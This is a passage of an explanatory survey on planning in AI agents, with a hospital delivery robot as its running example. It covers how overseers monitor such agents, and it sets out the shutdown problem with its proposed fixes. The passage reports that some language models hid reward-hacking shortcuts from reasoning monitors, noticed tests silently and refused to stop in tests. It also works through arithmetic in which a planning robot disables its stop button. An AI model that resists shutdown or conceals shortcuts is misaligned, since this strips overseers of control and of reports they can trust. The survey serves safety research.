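| Agent's route, pattern from probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, pattern from probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each test used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Random patterns often worked too, so some of the effect may come from simply disturbing the agent's memory. But the gap between random patterns and these ones is large in every layer, which is hard to explain unless the agent uses these patterns to decide where to go. The patterns also became readable during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

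This is convincing evidence for one agent in one game. The agent's board-shaped memory and repeated rounds of computation probably make planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues report similar signs in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, a network that passes its input through its layers once. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. The ResNet result matters most for the word "reactive", because such a network appears to map the current board straight to a move, as a reactive agent does, but may work out a route before it outputs the move.

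### Where language-model agents belong

A language-model agent fits neither the reactive nor the model-based design. A large language model produces text, and a program called a harness carries out the tool calls in that text and adds the results to the model's input. The usual version has no separate part that predicts the next state and no utility function that scores outcomes, so it does not fit the model-based design. It is not reactive either, because it keeps a record of the task so far and often writes out a plan before it acts.

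Zhu explains how the same training can teach one network both a policy, which chooses actions, and a world model, which predicts their results. If the training text contains sequences of observations and actions, the next item to predict is sometimes an action and sometimes the result of one. Zhu cautions that a plausible continuation may still be an inaccurate prediction, especially in unfamiliar situations or over long sequences.

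An agent's classification also depends on its harness. Some web agents use a language model to simulate the consequences of possible actions before choosing one, which makes them model-based in the full sense. In a simpler harness, the same language model might just produce the next action.

Language models can also plan without writing the plan out. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it gets to "accountant".

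The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Where "an" was correct, only the largest model chose it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". The largest model had internal features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. When the researchers switched such features off, the models became less likely to write "an". When they amplified the features fivefold in cases where a model had failed, the model did much better.

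That is planning only a word or so ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also describe a 2025 result by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before writing the second line, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The Qwen-3 models often picked a rhyme in advance but seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

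Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information a model contains from the information it uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the end of the first line. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models relied on the earlier rhyme word throughout. Similarly, the theorem of Richens and colleagues can show that an agent contains a model of the world, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

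The internal plans in these experiments are mostly short. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that signs of planning in two language models were drastically weaker further ahead, although they grew stronger as the context got longer. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that models keep some information about correct continuations they do not use. All the open models in these studies are small by current standards. Larger models may well plan further ahead, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size.

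These results also show that a model trained only to predict the next token can still learn to look ahead, because looking ahead can improve that prediction. For example, a model that has already selected "accountant" is better at choosing "an" before it.

### When the label "reactive" is still accurate

The label "reactive" is accurate for a delivery robot that runs on a few written rules, and an engineer can confirm this by reading them. It also reasonably describes a small trained network that only keeps the robot in the middle of a corridor and brakes for people. The sensors detect nearly everything this task requires and the results of each action appear almost at once, so the network would gain little from predicting further ahead.

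A narrow task supports the label when the agent's current surroundings contain enough cues for a good choice, the condition Kirsh stated for Brooks's robots. Narrowness alone is not enough, as the Sokoban agent shows. It plays a single game and still learned to plan, because short-sighted moves can make a level unsolvable. A hospital robot trained only to fit twenty deliveries into one round might also learn to plan.

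The label "reactive" does not reliably indicate that a general agent lacks a model of the world. If a hospital robot accepts almost any errand and reliably carries out long sequences of actions, its policy must contain a good deal of information about how the hospital responds to those actions. Calling the robot reactive then means only that nobody installed a planner. An inspector could test whether it plans anyway by giving it extra time before it moves and checking whether it solves problems that it otherwise fails. This test can miss a network that does all its looking ahead in a single pass.

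## What people can monitor in each kind of agent

A nurse at the ward's screen has a few seconds to see what the delivery robot is doing and where it will go next, while an inspector may have days to find out whether a network plans. How much the screen can show the nurse depends on how the robot chooses its actions.

If the robot runs on the behaviour tree described earlier, software can record the conditions and the active behaviour at every tick, such as "path clear, not at the ward, lamp not in view, following the corridor". People can use this record to see what the robot is doing and why. The record is accurate because the tree chose the action from those same conditions. It doesn't include where the robot will be in a minute, because the robot never predicts this.

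A decision-theoretic robot can display its beliefs, its intended plan and the outcome it predicts. At the junction, after a sensor report, the screen might read "short corridor blocked (77% likely), taking the long corridor, arriving in 7 minutes". This lets people catch mistakes early. If a porter in the short corridor sees that it is empty, staff know the robot's belief is wrong before it makes the detour.

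A trained network that turns camera images into wheel movements has neither kind of display. Its intermediate results are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers can sometimes recover a plan from these numbers. Bush and colleagues did so with the Sokoban agent, but they had to train a separate probe for each kind of fact they wanted to read.

### Checking a behaviour tree

Reactive agents' reputation for being easy to predict is partly deserved when the agent is small, because a program called a model checker can go through every situation the agent's rules allow and look for one that breaks a stated requirement.

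The checker can test whether the delivery tree with "is the stop button released?" at the start meets the requirement that the lid unlocks only at the ward. The tree has four conditions (button released, path clear, at the ward, lamp in view), which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The three actions that come before unlocking the lid (brake, drive towards the lamp, follow the corridor) can each return success, failure or running, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. The checker therefore tries 16 × 27 = 432 cases, and in 28 of them the robot unlocks its lid somewhere other than the ward.

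In one of these cases, the path is clear, the lamp is out of view, and "follow the corridor" returns success because the corridor has ended. The fallback "get to the ward" needs only one successful child, so it succeeds too, and the tick moves on to "unlock the lid". Whoever wrote the tree assumed that reaching the end of the corridor meant reaching the ward. Adding a second "at the ward?" condition directly before "unlock the lid" removes all 28 cases.

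Checking single ticks is enough here because this tree restarts from the root every time. If a sequence has memory, the checker must also track which child was running and follow the tree from one tick to the next. The checker would find the stop-button fault described earlier within two ticks, with the button released on the first and pressed on the second.

The check proves something only about the tree, not about the corridor. If the laser scanner misses a glass door, "is the path clear?" succeeds even though the door blocks the way. The robot has no world model, so engineers have to build one to prove that it never hits anything or that it always reaches the ward. Their model has to describe the building, the sensors and the people walking about. The checker would find the trap in the alcove if the floor plan were accurate, but would miss it if the plan were drawn before the partition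 went up.

Behaviours can also interact in ways that people miss when they read each one separately. Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and each has the rule "if something is ahead, steer towards the side with more room". Both steer towards the same wall and meet again. The other side now has more room, so both steer back, and they may repeat this until a person separates them. The rule is sensible when the obstacle is a parked trolley, so a person who tested one robot alone would find no fault with it.

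A small reactive agent's next move is predictable, but where it will be in five minutes is much less so. With a planner, the opposite is often true. Someone who knows only that a robot is going to the ward can predict fairly confidently that it will get there, but not which way it will turn at the junction.

### How far to trust a displayed plan

Engineers can also check planning agents. Suppose the hospital requires 95% of deliveries to arrive within ten minutes. If an engineer has computed the robot's policy in advance and it stays fixed, a checker only has to add up the probabilities of late trips. With the corridor sensor described earlier, the robot drives into an unreported blockage on 6 trips in 100, and those trips take 12 minutes. The others take 4 or 7 minutes. Only 94% of deliveries arrive on time, so the checker can tell before the robot is used that it doesn't meet the requirement.

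The calculation uses the robot's own model, so it repeats any mistake in that model. If the sensor breaks and reports nothing, the robot always takes the short corridor and is late on the 30% of trips when there is a blockage, but the checker still gives 6%. A robot that plans as it goes is harder to check, because engineers must either analyse the planning program or test each plan as it appears.

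A plan shown on a screen has the same weakness. "Arriving in 4 minutes" is a prediction from the model, and if the model is wrong, the screen can show the wrong time with no sign of the error. The plan may also change at any moment. If the robot replans once a second, as Nav2 does by default, and each new plan has a 2% chance of changing the route, the probability that the route stays the same for 30 seconds is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

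A plan can also be too long to show in full. One that allows for two possible sensor readings at each of ten junctions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. If the screen shows only the most likely branch, it leaves out what the robot will do if the corridor is blocked, which may be what the nurse wants to know. Some planners, such as MuZero, have nothing suitable to display because they predict positions only as lists of numbers.

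### Experiments on showing operators more

Psychologists have tested whether people supervise an automated system better when they see more of its reasoning. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common scheme with three levels of transparency. Level 1 covers the system's goals and proposed actions, level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. A behaviour tree can supply an action and the conditions that led to it, but level 3 requires a world model.

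*Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes one such experiment, in which 73 students each made 150 choices about which of two uninhabited vehicles suited a search mission, with lower or higher transparency about the automated advice. The researchers based the number of participants on their earlier experiments, in which transparency had an effect on accuracy of 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally considered small to medium.

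Most other experiments had similar results. In several studies covered by the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, operators who were shown more information made more correct decisions about an agent's proposals. In one study, they accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones. Some operators also responded faster. *Transparent Automated Advice* reports that extra information usually shortens decision time or leaves it unchanged. But it also mentions studies in which transparency did not help, or made people less accurate because they agreed too readily with the system.

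Recent experiments with software agents have used traces, which are records of an agent's steps and often of its reasoning. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared a new display with an existing dashboard. Eight people used both to answer questions such as how an agent had spent its time and what had gone wrong. Their accuracy was 80% with the dashboard and 93% with the new display, which was also faster for all five types of question. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that people understood runs and located errors faster and more accurately with a visual trace than with a coding agent's ordinary log. Both studies tested the researchers' own tools, and *AgentGUI* had a very small sample.

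*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies. In the first, people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

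These results are compatible because the tasks were different. *AgentGUI* asked people to find facts in a record, while *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* asked them to judge whether an agent was right about something. A clearer display helps a nurse find the robot's planned route quickly, but the nurse also has to know something about the building to notice that the route is bad.

The form of an explanation affects how tiring it is to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) showed people questions, answers and one of four kinds of reasoning. The researchers expected the reasoning that most improves a model's accuracy to be harder for people to read. Readers' workload differed significantly on every measure between the raw reasoning of the language model DeepSeek R1 and reasoning that an algorithm had generated to be correct.

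### Written reasoning as a window on trained agents

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning is the easiest thing to monitor in a trained agent because a person or another program can read it. It is useful only as long as it reflects what leads to the action, and training can weaken that link.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

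Training favours taking a shortcut without mentioning it, because the model gets the grade either way and is penalised only if it writes about the shortcut.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to words associated with cheating. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. If those features are a good guide, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Monitoring only the reasoning would have shown a large improvement while the problem grew.

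In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that applied the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused mentions to drop in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Written reasoning may become less informative even without such accidents. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some models can also control what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark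 that measures the ability did not exist yet.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language. The tool is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of them. The second estimates the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original numbers, so a description that leaves out important information leads to a poor score.

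Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this down, so someone reading only its reasoning would have missed it. Automated auditors with the tool also did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so a description could contain a false detail without harming the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A robot driven by a network is therefore much harder to monitor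 reliably than one driven by a behaviour tree, whose tick record needs no translation.

### How developers oversee software agents

Even a perfect display is useless if nobody looks at it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used software agents several times a week. The interviews revealed four forms of oversight work:

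| Form | When | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete | Agents did not always follow instructions |
| Co-planning | Before the agent started work | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts | Developers could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
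| Real-time monitoring | While the agent worked | Glanced at logs or reasoning, paused or stopped the agent | Stated reasons could be wrong, and corrections often failed |
| Post hoc review | After the agent finished | Read the changed code, ran tests | The code was unfamiliar, and every fix meant another review |

Most developers never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that developers monitored so little in real time because they gave agents small tasks that were quick to finish and easy to test afterwards.

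Many developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it then did. One looked only at the plan and the result. This saves a lot of reading, but it fails whenever an agent departs from its plan. One developer complained that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". Another estimated that the reasons an agent gives for its actions are wrong about 10% of the time, and that the agent sounds just as confident when they are wrong.

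Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced users with small tasks, so the study can't show how common these habits are. Other research suggests that attention fades. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of their assistant's work. It also cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, which found that the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected whether users could correct them.

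### Fixing conditions in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that watching agents in real time has limits that better displays cannot remove. It gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. If the agent handles 60 and each check takes half a minute, the leader spends half of every hour checking, which leaves little point in having the agent. Looking only at overall patterns saves time, but a pattern may not become visible until it has done harm.

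In their example, the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Most of the declined requests happen to come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students and would reject this pattern at once, but would find nothing wrong with any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues conclude that people should do more of the work before the agent acts. They recommend a written agenda with four kinds of content. For the delivery robot, it might include:

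- purposes, such as delivering urgent medicines before routine ones
- boundaries, such as staying out of the children's ward at night
- considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as that patients' sleep matters more than saving a minute
- escalation triggers, such as calling the pharmacy if an urgent medicine will probably be late

After each period of work, people inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda. They still watch in real time, but the triggers determine when someone has to step in. Baum and colleagues take this division of labour partly from research on supervising automated machinery, where monitoring is the hardest job to keep doing well because people's attention drifts.

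An agenda has to suit the agent's architecture. A behaviour tree can express a boundary as a condition that a model checker can test, but it cannot apply the trigger about late medicines because it doesn't predict arrival times. It would need a cruder trigger, such as calling for help after standing still for five minutes. A planner can apply the trigger as written and can weight patients' sleep in its utility function. In a trained network, neither the trigger nor the weight is certain to have any effect unless separate software enforces it. Baum and colleagues accept this and hold that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless a mechanism makes the agent respond to it.

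Their argument against relying on constant watching is convincing, at least for agents that take many small actions. Their remedy is less complete, because a trigger catches only what somebody thought to define. Unless the research leader had decided beforehand to count refused students, nobody would notice the pattern until the inspection, after a week of refusals. Triggers based on the agent's own uncertainty can also miss confident errors. The delivery robot with the broken sensor estimates a 91% chance that the short corridor is clear each time it drives into a blockage, so a low-confidence trigger may never go off. A trigger based on arrival times that the ward records itself would go off after a few late deliveries, whatever the robot's model predicts.

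## Why an agent that plans may resist being switched off, and the replies

An alarm about late deliveries is useful only if somebody can then stop the robot. An agent that plans may have a reason to prevent that, even if nobody designed it to protect itself. The argument has four premises:

- The agent ranks its actions by the results it predicts over the long run.
- Its world model includes the stop, so it can predict when someone may press the button and what happens then.
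- By the agent's own utility, a stop is worse than carrying on.
- Some available action makes a stop less likely and costs the agent less than it gains.

If all four conditions hold, the agent takes that action. Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points for a delivery, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will stop it on the way, in which case it gets 0. Disabling the button uses time and battery worth 1 point.

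Leave the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot disables the button. It would leave the button alone if disabling it meant losing more than 2 points, or if the chance of a stop were below 10%.

Some people have replied that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) answer this in *The Off-Switch Game* with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot in the example gets points only for deliveries, but that gives it a reason to stay on, because it can't make deliveries when it is off.

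### Reactive and short-sighted agents

The first two premises do not hold for a robot that follows a beacon and avoids obstacles. It predicts nothing and has no model that could include the stop, so it never compares 8 with 9. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Corrigibility* that simple agents are easy to program to shut down when someone presses a button. The difficulty begins when an agent can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or talking people out of pressing the button.

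A myopic robot counts only the immediate result of its next action. It leaves the button alone because disabling it loses a point now and brings a benefit only minutes later. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent need not have a world model. Myopia is not complete protection, though. The robot may still swerve if a nurse is already reaching for the button and its next move earns a reward.

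Many planners give later rewards less weight but don't ignore them. Suppose a robot is *n* steps from the ward and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Disabling the button loses it 1 point now, for a later gain with a present value of 0.2 × 10 × 0.9ⁿ points. That value is 1.06 at six steps and 0.96 at seven, so the robot disables the button only when it is within six steps of the ward.

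Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, treats a short planning horizon as a safety feature. An agent that plans only *N* steps ahead never starts a project whose benefits would come after those *N* steps, which makes its actions easier to interpret. But a short horizon also kept the delivery robot stuck in the alcove.

### Resistance without prediction

An agent that predicts nothing can also be hard to stop. When only its bottom layer is running, the three-layer delivery robot moves away from anything that pushes it with a force of at least 0.1. A nurse who walks up to press the button exerts that force from about 3.2 metres away, so the robot backs off until a wall blocks it.

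Training can also give a model-free robot the habit of avoiding a ward where staff often stop it, though this depends on the learning algorithm (Q-learning and Sarsa differ, for example). Some language models have refused to stop in tests, but we can't tell from a refusal alone whether prediction or habit caused it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes building such tests from records of agents' runs.

A planning agent can also block its own shutdown by accident. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, imagines an agent that wants only to make paperclips and does not care when it shuts down. It builds a factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only stop button.

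So people may be unable to stop an agent even if it has no planner. However, accidents and reflexes are easier to fix because they don't adapt. If the hospital adds a radio stop, the robot that backs away from people can't avoid it. Thornley recommends having several ways to stop an agent because it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. A planner that loses points when it is stopped might disable the radio as well.

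### Where designers can intervene

A planner's explicit model and utility also let designers change the utility of a stop, remove the stop from the world model, restrict which outcomes the agent compares, or make the agent uncertain about its goal. A trained network that shies away from hands may have no separate parts that designers could change in these ways. Designers could instead deprive the agent of any means of resisting, but *The shutdown problem*, an earlier essay on Thornley's proposal, points out that the tools and knowledge an agent could use to resist also make it useful.

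The simplest change is to award points for a stop. If a stop is worth *c* points, leaving the button alone is worth 8 + 0.2*c*, and disabling it is still worth 9. The robot therefore leaves the button alone if *c* is above 5. But if *c* is 12, the robot can gain by blocking a doorway until somebody stops it. Even if it loses a point for doing so, it gets 11, compared with 10.4 for driving normally.

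Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. The agent will give up points to prevent a stop if *c* is too low, and to cause one if *c* is too high. The safe range shrinks as the agent loses fewer points by interfering. If either kind of interference loses it only 0.1 points, *c* has to lie between 9.5 and about 10.1. The right value also changes whenever the agent's prospects do, so no fixed award will work for long.

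Another proposal is to reward shutdown so highly that the agent prefers to be off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes agents with this preference. The reasoning is that such an agent would shut itself down as soon as it became able to do damage. Its designers then have to make useful work its only way to get switched off.

### Utility indifference

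Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from an AI whose overseer sits with a finger on a detonator. An AI that wants to keep running has a reason to take control of the detonator or the overseer, so Armstrong looks for a way to make it indifferent to the detonation. Soares and colleagues study a version in which the compensation for a stop adjusts itself:

*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button

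*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody presses it

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

Here *U*ₙ is the utility for the agent's normal task, *U*ₛ is a utility that rewards shutting down, and *a* is the agent's action before anyone presses the button. The term *f*(*a*) is the utility the agent would have expected without a press, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. For the delivery robot, leaving the button alone is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, and disabling it is worth 9. After a press, the robot can no longer change *f*(*a*), so it does best by shutting down.

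Until somebody presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it were sure that nobody will. Soares and colleagues show that this leads to strange behaviour. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent can first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. Similarly, a delivery robot might arrange for somebody to stop it whenever a trip goes badly.

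The agent also has no reason to make other machines obey the button. In another of their examples, it writes the control software for heavy building machinery. If making the machines halt when someone presses the button takes even slightly more work, the agent leaves that feature out. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but they consider this problem harder.

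*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports progress on both. Its method trains agents to act as if they could refuse a stop request without penalty, but to accept the request once it arrives. According to the paper, an agent with the transformed goal shuts down on request, does not prevent or provoke the request, and otherwise pursues its task. An extension covers any new agents that the agent creates. The method also works for model-free agents, which have no explicit model for designers to edit.

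### Planning without the stop

Holtman removes the incentive to disable the button by changing the world model instead of the utility. The agent learns a model from real experience but plans in an altered version where the button doesn't stop it. In the real world, a separate mechanism checks the button and makes the agent do nothing after a press. The delivery robot can still predict that somebody will press the button, but in its plans it keeps driving after the press. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 10, and disabling it is worth 9.

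This design also avoids the trick with the coin. In the altered model, pressing the button on tails doesn't stop the agent or improve the result, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the button stands in the way of its reward. Holtman replies that this confuses the altered model with the real world. The agent maximises reward only in the model, where the button doesn't stand in its way, and then carries out the same actions in the real world.

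The main difficulty is that the altered model still contains people. Holtman imagines an agent that considers threatening people into helping it produce paperclips. The people in its model react much as real people would, and threats work better on them if the agent first blocks their access to the button. The hospital robot could have a milder version of this problem. If nurses who press the button tend to stand in front of the robot for a minute afterwards, the model omits the stop but includes the delay, so the planner gains by avoiding those nurses.

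Planning with a false model also makes the robot less useful. Suppose staff stop all the robots for cleaning at six. A robot that ignores stops when it plans may set off with insulin at two minutes to six and then stand in a corridor with it. An agent with utility indifference makes the same mistake. Holtman also warns that errors in the learned model or random exploration could still damage the stop mechanism, and recommends several independent safeguards because no technique reduces these risks to zero.

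### Incomplete preferences

Thornley traces the need for exact compensation to the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. If such an agent is indifferent between running for a short time and running for a long time, the slightest improvement to the longer run makes it prefer that one, and it may then resist being switched off.

Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs in which they shut down after the same number of steps. Such an agent chooses at random between the best short run and the best long one, however much better one of them becomes. People can lack preferences in a similar but more limited way. In Thornley's example, someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No scoring system with one number per flavour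 can represent these choices.

Suppose that disabling the delivery robot's button reduces the chance of a stop from 20% to 1%, because people can still cut the power:

| Choice | If someone stops it | If nobody does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Disable the button | −1 | 9 | 8.9 |

An ordinary planner compares each choice's average result across the two possible run lengths and disables the shutdown button. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately at each run length, and leaving the button alone is better at both. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different run lengths.

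The agent can still invest for the future. Suppose it can earn a user $1 now, or $3 one step later if it is still running, and that it may run for one step or two. Taking the $1 earns $1 for either run length, which sums to 2. Waiting earns $0 if the agent runs for one step and $3 if it runs for two, which sums to 3. Thornley's rule adds up the utilities for each run length and ignores their probabilities, so the agent waits. The drawback is that it would also wait if it had a 99% chance of being switched off before the second step.

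The safety argument works only if resisting leaves the agent worse off at every run length. An agent might take successful resistance as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more in a long run after resisting. The table would then no longer show that leaving the button alone is better. Thornley expects this to matter little in practice, partly because succeeding with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting. The agent might also build new agents that resist shutdown, though copies of itself would share its neutrality.

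In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent should often prefer a longer run because it can do more good that way. In one simulated game, an agent can press a button that gives it three more steps, enough to collect both coins on the board. An ordinary agent presses it, but a neutral one does so only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. This is a serious drawback wherever running longer is part of doing the job well, as when a robot recharges its battery.

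*Towards shutdownable agents* tested the idea on two small language models by giving them less reward each time they repeated a run length. The researchers then offered the models choices in which they could sacrifice points to make an early shutdown less likely. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. This drop is encouraging because the training had not included such choices. But the tests used written multiple-choice questions, and a probability of 0.30 is still well above zero. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying it would have improved its score at every run length.

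### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent an incentive to let a person switch it off. Their robot tries to maximise the person's utility without exact information about what that is. It can act at once, which amounts to disabling the off-switch, or switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the delivery robot is considering a shortcut through a ward at night. With probability 0.7 the shortcut is worth 10, and with probability 0.3 it wakes patients and is worth −20. The nurse knows which is the case, but the robot does not.

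| Choice | Shortcut is good (70%) | Shortcut is bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational nurse | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because the nurse stops the robot exactly when the shortcut is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds only because the nurse's decision depends on whether the shortcut is good. If the off-switch worked at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

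If the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This falls below 1, the value of acting at once, when *e* exceeds 6/13 (about 0.46), so the robot would defer to almost anyone who does better than a coin toss.

The robot defers much less readily when it is confident. With a 99% belief that the shortcut is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot stops deferring when *e* exceeds about 2%. If it is certain, any chance of error is enough to stop it deferring. Sometimes it is right not to defer, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch. But the robot reasons the same way when its confidence is misplaced. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that an agent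 with wrong starting beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

Wängberg and colleagues extend the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. Forbidding good actions and allowing bad ones can have different effects. If a nurse forbids every bad shortcut but also 90% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 0.7, compared with 1 for acting at once, so the robot goes ahead without asking. If the nurse allows everything, waiting is also worth 1.

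Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn about the person's utility only through the off-switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

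Soares and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Suppose an agent is uncertain about what people want, but its designers have defined "what people want" as whatever gives them the most inner satisfaction. The agent may study whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction and still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people most, but not about the definition, which is wrong. This objection applies to any version of the game in which designers have to specify what the robot is uncertain about.

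*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns the person's utility. The person first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates the person's tastes from these choices and then acts, does nothing or defers. If the person sometimes errs, the robot defers only if it is uncertain, and even then not always.

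They also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 imperfect choices in each message. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked the uncertainty in their estimates sometimes deferred, even when they used rough approximations. If communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers even to a perfectly rational person, since it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has. A hospital that penalises its robots for bothering nurses would therefore give them less reason to ask.

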